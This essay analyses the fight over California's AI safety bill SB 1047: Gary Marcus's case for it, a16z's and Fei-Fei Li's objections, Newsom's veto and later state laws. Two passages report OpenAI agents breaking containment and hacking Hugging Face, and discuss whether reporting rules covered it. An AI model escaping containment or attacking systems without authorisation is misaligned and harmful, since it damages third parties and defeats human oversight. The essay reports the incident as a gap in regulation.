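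Ramaswamy made a more careful version of the argument in a16z's letter. He accepted that perjury had to be wilful, but pointed out that the certificate had to include assessments of uncertain matters, such as the size of the harms a model might cause. He thought an officer could face prosecution for leaving out an unlikely disaster. This does not follow from his own account of the law, because an officer who honestly considered the disaster too remote to mention would not have lied.

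He argued more convincingly that lawyers would advise officers to list every conceivable risk, making the certificates less informative. Ramaswamy cited research on financial reporting which found that, beyond a certain point, more disclosure led analysts to make worse decisions. The legislature dropped the perjury clause, leaving only civil penalties for false statements, according to Campus Technology's *California AI Regulation Bill Advances to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024).

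### What a16z got right

Marcus believed many of the arguments from a16z and its allies rested on misrepresentation. The journalist Garrison Lovely made the same charge in an article he co-wrote. In *Lies and deception*, Lovely nevertheless accepted that there was a reasonable case against the bill and credited two other critics, Timothy Lee and Dean Ball, with making it in good faith. The letter of 2 August deserves some of the same credit, because several of its objections were sound.

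Wiener had written that the attorney general could sue only if a developer neglected its duties and a catastrophe then occurred. This was incorrect, since the June text already allowed the attorney general to act on an imminent threat to public safety. According to Brookings, until the August amendments the bill would also have let the state sue over negligent safety practices before any harm occurred. So a16z was right that the bill created new liability. The firm also noticed that if a court ordered a developer to shut down its model, startups that used the model through the developer's servers would lose access to it, even though they had no duties under the bill.

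The complaint about vagueness was partly justified. The broad definition of artificial intelligence did not matter much, because the bill applied only to models above the thresholds. But the bill explained "reasonable assurance" only by stating what it did not mean, and auditors had no agreed tests to use. Replacing the phrase with "reasonable care" gave courts a familiar standard but did not supply those tests. The firm was also concerned that competitors could obtain confidential safety documents through public records requests, and the final text addressed this by exempting the protocols and audit reports.

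Wiener had cited a new advisory committee as a sign of support for open source. Ramaswamy replied that the committee gave open-source developers no actual protection, and he was right that the bill did not exempt them. He also feared that courts would treat the committee's guidelines as binding in practice. That was less likely, since under the June text the guidelines were for models that could not cause critical harm.

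Ramaswamy's constitutional objections still applied after all the amendments. Under the dormant Commerce Clause doctrine, courts can strike down a state law if it burdens trade between states far more than it benefits the state. Ramaswamy called the bill's benefits to California "essentially nil", which assumes that the risk of catastrophe was negligible or that the safeguards would not reduce it. He had a firmer basis for objecting that the bill did not require any connection with California. Wiener thought it applied to developers doing business in the state, but the bill's definitions of "developer" and "person" did not include this condition. A court might have read the condition into the law, but the veto meant that no court had to decide.

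### What Li proposed instead

Marcus also complained that Li had not suggested another way to deal with mass casualties, large cyberattacks or the other harms the bill covered. Li had written that she favoured legislation, offered to help Wiener draft it, and called for a "moonshot mentality" in public investment. None of this covered who should test a dangerous model or what should happen if the model failed. Her complaint that the bill ignored bias and deepfakes was accurate, but it was a reason to pass other bills alongside SB 1047.

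He ended by comparing AI with medicines, aircraft and cars, whose makers must evaluate safety according to set standards. The comparison supports compulsory testing in principle, but those industries have established tests and AI developers did not, a difficulty a16z had raised. Marcus could reasonably have replied that a legal duty to test would give companies a reason to develop the tests.

### Li's company and a16z

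In his open letter, Marcus wrote that he was sure Li had made her argument in good faith. He was less generous after the mid-August amendments, when his post *Why California’s AI safety bill should (still) be signed into law* listed a16z and "at least one prominent academic they have heavily invested in" among the bill's opponents. He did not name the academic, but the description fits Li, who had founded the AI startup World Labs.

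After the veto, Lovely reported in *With Newsom's veto, big tech beats democracy* that a16z had backed Li's billion-dollar company. He pointed out that neither Fortune nor the congressional statements citing Li had mentioned this. Fortune's note about her described her only as a computer scientist and the "Godmother of AI".

Fortune should have disclosed the connection, especially since politicians were citing Li as an independent academic authority. But the investment does not show that she was insincere. She had obvious academic reasons to care about open models, and World Labs had only a limited stake in the outcome. The company had raised $230 million, according to Fortune (2024), and the bill would have covered it only if it spent more than two-fifths of that on computing for a single model. Marcus also made the charge difficult to answer by hinting at a conflict of interest without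 naming anyone.

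## Why Marcus backed a weakened bill, and his criticism of Newsom's veto

The August amendments to SB 1047 dismayed Marcus. In a mid-August post that began "Thursday broke my heart", he wrote that last-minute negotiations had significantly weakened the bill, but that the legislature should still pass it and Newsom should sign it. He also predicted what would happen if the bill failed and if it became law.

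### What the amendments cost

Marcus relied on the technology ethicist Carissa Véliz's list of the ways the bill had been weakened. By her account, the attorney general could no longer sue over negligent safety practices before a catastrophe, and Marcus concluded that the state could use the bill only after something very bad had happened. He also found the new "reasonable care" standard rather weak, though he noted that he was a lawyer's son and not a lawyer. He thought that companies worth billions might defeat it in court, that cases could take years, and that some firms might take the risk and let their lawyers deal with the consequences.

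Marcus was too pessimistic about when the state could act. The final text still let the attorney general sue before any harm occurred, and most of the developer's duties applied before any disaster.

"Reasonable care" may not have been the weaker standard, since a rich company could have argued for years about what the vaguer "reasonable assurance" meant.

### Why he still wanted it signed

Marcus mainly hoped that the bill would work as a deterrent. He wrote that it would be good if it made even one company think harder about what it was doing. He accused OpenAI of talking up safety research but putting too little into it. He also complained that the heads of companies like Anthropic warned that AI might kill everyone but built it as fast as they could.

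Marcus thought SB 1047 could prevent a repeat of the Ford Pinto, a 1970s car notorious for fuel-tank fires after rear-end collisions. A company worried about lawsuits may avoid looking for dangers, since its own test results could become evidence against it. Under the bill, courts would have weighed how rigorously a developer had investigated the risks, so a failure to look would have counted against the company too.

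Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, gave Marcus a more modest argument for the bill in a phone call. He thought it mostly clarified liability that probably existed already, because AI developers, like everyone else, have a duty to take reasonable care. He still saw value in clarifying it, because the law cannot deter people who do not know it applies to them.

The largest AI companies employ many lawyers who understand negligence, but those lawyers could not know how a court would apply it to a model that somebody else had misused. The bill's list of factors would have given them a partial answer. Marcus's position also has some tension in it, since a standard that rich companies can easily defeat will not deter them much. The bill's deterrent effect would have depended on the attorney general having good evidence.

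Whistleblower protection was important because often only an employee knows whether a company is following its published safety plan. Marcus wrote that former OpenAI employees had made clear how critical this protection was.

Marcus said his most important reason for backing the bill was that its failure would hurt later state and federal efforts, because people would conclude that "Big Tech always wins" and "nobody will bother" to try again.

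### Did the bill endorse the hype?

Marcus accepted that the bill was too narrow. He quoted a letter from Zoe Lofgren, a Democratic congresswoman from San José who opposed the bill. She thought it was skewed towards hypothetical existential risks and largely ignored demonstrable ones such as misinformation, discrimination and deepfakes. Marcus found other parts of her letter problematic, but he too feared that legislators would pass SB 1047 and decide that they had taken care of AI. Wiener had told her in reply that the bill was one of many.

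A reader commenting on the post went further and called the bill silly. The reader argued that language models can only model language and provide no information that people could not find elsewhere. In the reader's view, the bill would help the industry, because by preparing for catastrophes California would be giving "government certification to the hype" about these models. The reader also expected auditors to collect large fees for certifying that harmless products were safe.

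This objection was awkward for Marcus, who had spent years arguing that AI companies exaggerate what their products can do. He had partly answered it in his 2023 essay on AI risk, where he argued that a system can be dangerous without being very intelligent. But that argument works best for misinformation and fraud, where a system can do damage by being cheap, widely available and wrong. To help somebody build a biological weapon, a system has to get difficult things right. Because Marcus had a low opinion of language models, he had less reason than the bill's more worried supporters to expect the disasters it described.

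The bill itself provided a better answer, because it required developers to find out whether their models were dangerous and did not declare that any were. It also excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably get elsewhere. Someone can consistently think that a product is overrated and that its maker should test it. If the reader was right, the tests would have found nothing and the companies would have lost some time and money.

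The reader also doubted that any future model would be dangerous enough to justify the bill. That doubt looks much less plausible now. The local news site Mission Local reported that OpenAI agents had broken containment and hacked Hugging Face, the open-source platform (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). The same month, the Governor of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) cited several apparent attempts by individuals to create bioweapons with AI products.

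### Newsom's reasons

The reader had also said that a dangerous model might one day cost less than $100 million to train. Newsom raised a similar objection six weeks later in his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024). He wrote that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous.

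Newsom had identified a real gap in the bill. If dangerous abilities had become cheap to develop, the law would not have covered them until the legislature lowered the $100 million floor. But the legislature could have made that change later, so the gap was a poor reason to leave the largest models without any special rules in the meantime. The floor was meant to reassure startups. According to the blogger thezvi, in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, Newsom himself had warned weeks before the veto that the bill might have a "chilling effect".

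Newsom also objected that the bill applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system, regardless of whether the system worked in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data. As thezvi pointed out, this misdescribes the bill. The bill required the developer to decide whether the model as a whole was safe to release, and it placed no duties on a shop that then used the model to answer customers' questions.

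Newsom's alternative resembled Andrew Ng's argument about electric motors, and had the same difficulty with deliberate attacks. *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story*, an Astral Codex Ten blog post supporting the bill, gave the example of al-Qaeda fine-tuning one of Meta's models for terrorism. Rules for users would help in that case only if al-Qaeda followed them.

Finally, Newsom wanted regulation to rest on an empirical analysis of how AI systems and their capabilities were developing. This was reasonable, but the companies held much of the evidence. The bill's tests, published plans and audits would have revealed some of it.

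On other questions, Newsom agreed with the bill's supporters. He wrote that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, that developers must adopt safety protocols, and that the state might well have to act alone if Congress did not. In a statement on the veto, Senator Scott Wiener said Newsom's message had criticised the bill both for doing too little and for going too far. He also said that companies building an extremely powerful technology now faced no binding restrictions from American policymakers.

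### Marcus's response, and the role of money

Reacting to the veto in *California Blinks*, a report by San Francisco's public broadcaster KQED, Marcus repeated that the legislature had watered the bill down and said its value had been mainly symbolic. He thought Newsom had signaled to Silicon Valley, by vetoing the bill, that it could "cause enormous chaos, and probably nobody's going to make them fix it."

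This was too strong as a statement about the law. Ramakrishnan had told Marcus in August that developers were probably already liable for carelessness, and the veto did not change that. Marcus also undersold the bill by calling it mainly symbolic. Its audits and whistleblower protections were practical measures, and he had praised the whistleblower protections himself. His point about the signal is more persuasive, because opponents had defeated the bill even after winning most of the changes they asked for.

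KQED also attributed a broader explanation to critics like Marcus: the biggest technology companies had become so rich and powerful that few American politicians would oppose them. Other supporters agreed, and Transformer's *Gavin Newsom has caved to the billionaires* made the charge in its title.

Astral Codex Ten gave more detail about the veto, partly from anonymous sources. The investor Ron Conway, an ally and major donor of Newsom's, apparently lobbied against SB 1047. Conway had helped organise the technology industry against the 2021 attempt to recall the governor, and had given $200,000 to the campaign against the recall. The investors Reid Hoffman and Garry Tan also opposed the bill. Californians favoured it by 62 percent to 25 in a poll whose wording both sides had helped to write, so Newsom was not simply following public opinion.

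This evidence shows that opponents had good access to Newsom, but not that their money decided the matter. Supporters lobbied him heavily too, and they included Hollywood celebrities and Elon Musk, who was richer than any of the investors on the other side. Thad Kousser, a political scientist at UC San Diego, gave KQED the more charitable explanation that Newsom could not predict exactly how the bill would affect the industry and, after so many warnings, may have thought a veto was safer.

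In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, thezvi listed three possible motives for the veto: worry about innovation, successful lobbying and presidential ambition. He did not believe that Newsom would have signed a more comprehensive bill. Dean Ball, a critic of SB 1047, took some of the veto message at face value, but he meant only that Newsom sincerely wanted to regulate AI in future.

Newsom's later conduct supports Ball on that point. He convened a group of experts, and Wiener used its recommendations to expand his next bill, according to the senator's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. Newsom signed that bill, SB 53, exactly a year after the veto. But SB 53 makes his complaint about size look less sincere. According to the law firm newsletter WSGR Data Advisor, most of its requirements apply only to "large frontier developers", a category that depends partly on the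 computing power used in training. Newsom seems to have wanted some regulation, but nothing as demanding as SB 1047. Lobbying probably helped persuade him to veto it, which is a weaker claim than Marcus's.

### Did defeat discourage later laws?

Marcus wrongly predicted that nobody would bother to try again. California enacted SB 53, and New York enacted its RAISE Act in December 2025. Illinois also had a frontier AI law by October 2026, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank. All three states' laws deal with transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. In September 2026 California added two laws on AI auditing, SB 813 and AB 1405.

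He was closer to the truth if he meant that later laws would be weaker. SB 53 lost safety and liability provisions after the industry lobbied against them (Winshell, 2025, *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, San Francisco Public Press). According to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025), late amendments also narrowed which employees its whistleblower rules protect. The table compares SB 1047 with California law in November 2026, using the summary in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026).

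| Measure | SB 1047 as passed | California law in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Published safety plan | Required | Required by SB 53 |
| Incident reports | Required within 72 hours | Required by SB 53 for critical incidents |
| Whistleblower protection | Employees and contractors | Narrower, under SB 53 |
| Independent audits | Required every year from 2026 | Voluntary under SB 813; auditors must register from 2029 under AB 1405 |
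| Safety standard before release | No release with an unreasonable risk of critical harm | None |
| Full shutdown | Required | Under study |

The Hugging Face hack exposed one of the gaps. California officials said the hack fell below SB 53's reporting threshold, and Wiener called the choice of the narrower law a mistake, Pho reported. SB 1047 might have required OpenAI to report the hack. Its definition of a safety incident included a model acting on its own in ways no user had requested, but only if this demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm, a condition lawyers could also have disputed.

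Nine days after Pho's article, Newsom ordered state agencies to work on new safety rules, including some ideas from the bill he had vetoed. One was the "kill switch", as Kuang (2026) noted in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*. The order asked experts to consider the idea along with independent audits, according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (2026). It did not require companies to install a kill switch. The recommendations were due on 16 November.

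Federal efforts stalled, as Marcus had feared, but there is little sign that SB 1047's defeat was why. In *The best AI bill yet may not get far*, a June 2026 article on the proposed Great American AI Act, Hashim blamed ordinary party politics. House Democrats did not want to give Republicans a victory before the midterm elections, and Republican leaders reportedly had doubts too.

### Would companies have left California?

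Marcus also predicted that if SB 1047 became law, innovation would continue "just fine" and no major technology company would leave California. He expected this to discredit much of what a16z had said. Newsom's veto meant nobody could test the prediction directly.

SB 53, most of which has been in force since 1 January 2026, is a partial test of whether regulation drives AI companies out of California. Newsom said in his veto message that the state was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, and he gave the same number for the top 50 private AI companies in his executive order of September 2026. These figures don't suggest an exodus, but some companies could have left and been replaced by others, and Newsom had an interest in presenting his state as a success.

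SB 53 also gave companies less reason to leave than SB 1047 would have, because it did not require audits or forbid the release of a dangerous model. SB 53 is therefore weak evidence about a16z's more serious concern, that developers would stop publishing open-source models for fear of liability. Still, Marcus had good reason to doubt that companies would flee. If SB 1047 had worked as Wiener intended, a company that moved its head office to Texas would have escaped it only by also giving up its Californian customers.

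### State laws and federal laws

In the August post, Marcus had conceded a common industry argument. He wanted federal legislation, and wrote that "a messy state-by-state patchwork" was one thing that could actually stifle AI development. OpenAI made a similar argument against SB 1047 a few days later, but Marcus and the company disagreed about what states should do while Congress did nothing.

Marcus explained his position more fully when Congress considered banning state regulation of AI for ten years. In *On AI Policy, Congress Shouldn’t Cut States Off at the Knees* (2025), Katie Fry Hester, a Democratic state senator in Maryland, and Marcus objected that the ban would remove state protections without replacing them with federal ones. They noted that it would also block laws of the kind California's legislature had tried to pass, which would make AI companies liable for catastrophic damage.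 The Senate rejected a similar proposal by 99 votes to 1.

That November, as the White House prepared to act without Congress, Marcus wrote in *Mayday* that replacing state standards with federal ones made sense only if sensible federal standards existed. This is compatible with what he wrote in 2024. He thought a patchwork of state standards, despite its drawbacks, was better than nothing.

In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order intended to block state AI laws. In *A sad day for America*, Marcus complained that the country now had "essentially zero regulation" and needed something between that and overregulation. He was exaggerating, since Newsom had signed SB 53 less than three months earlier and it took effect as planned in January. Marcus also doubted whether the order would survive in court.

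Marcus later opposed a stricter bill. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a permanent ban on artificial superintelligence, meaning AI more capable than people. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Marcus (2026) called the ban too broad and said it would guarantee that the United States fell behind. He also thought the bill focused too much on hypothetical future risks at the expense of current ones. Lofgren had made a similar complaint about SB 1047. Marcus could consistently support SB 1047 and oppose the ban because SB 1047 would have let companies keep building large models if they took suitable precautions.

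Marcus was open to a temporary pause, perhaps lasting years, and still wanted a federal AI agency. The Sanders bill went some way towards providing one, since it would have created a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to Barrett (2026), in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*. Instead of the ban, Marcus recommended wording by Anthony Aguirre that would let developers build more powerful general systems only after showing a capable independent authority, "with high assurance", that they could control them. That would be much stricter than SB 1047, which let each company decide for itself whether its model was safe to release.
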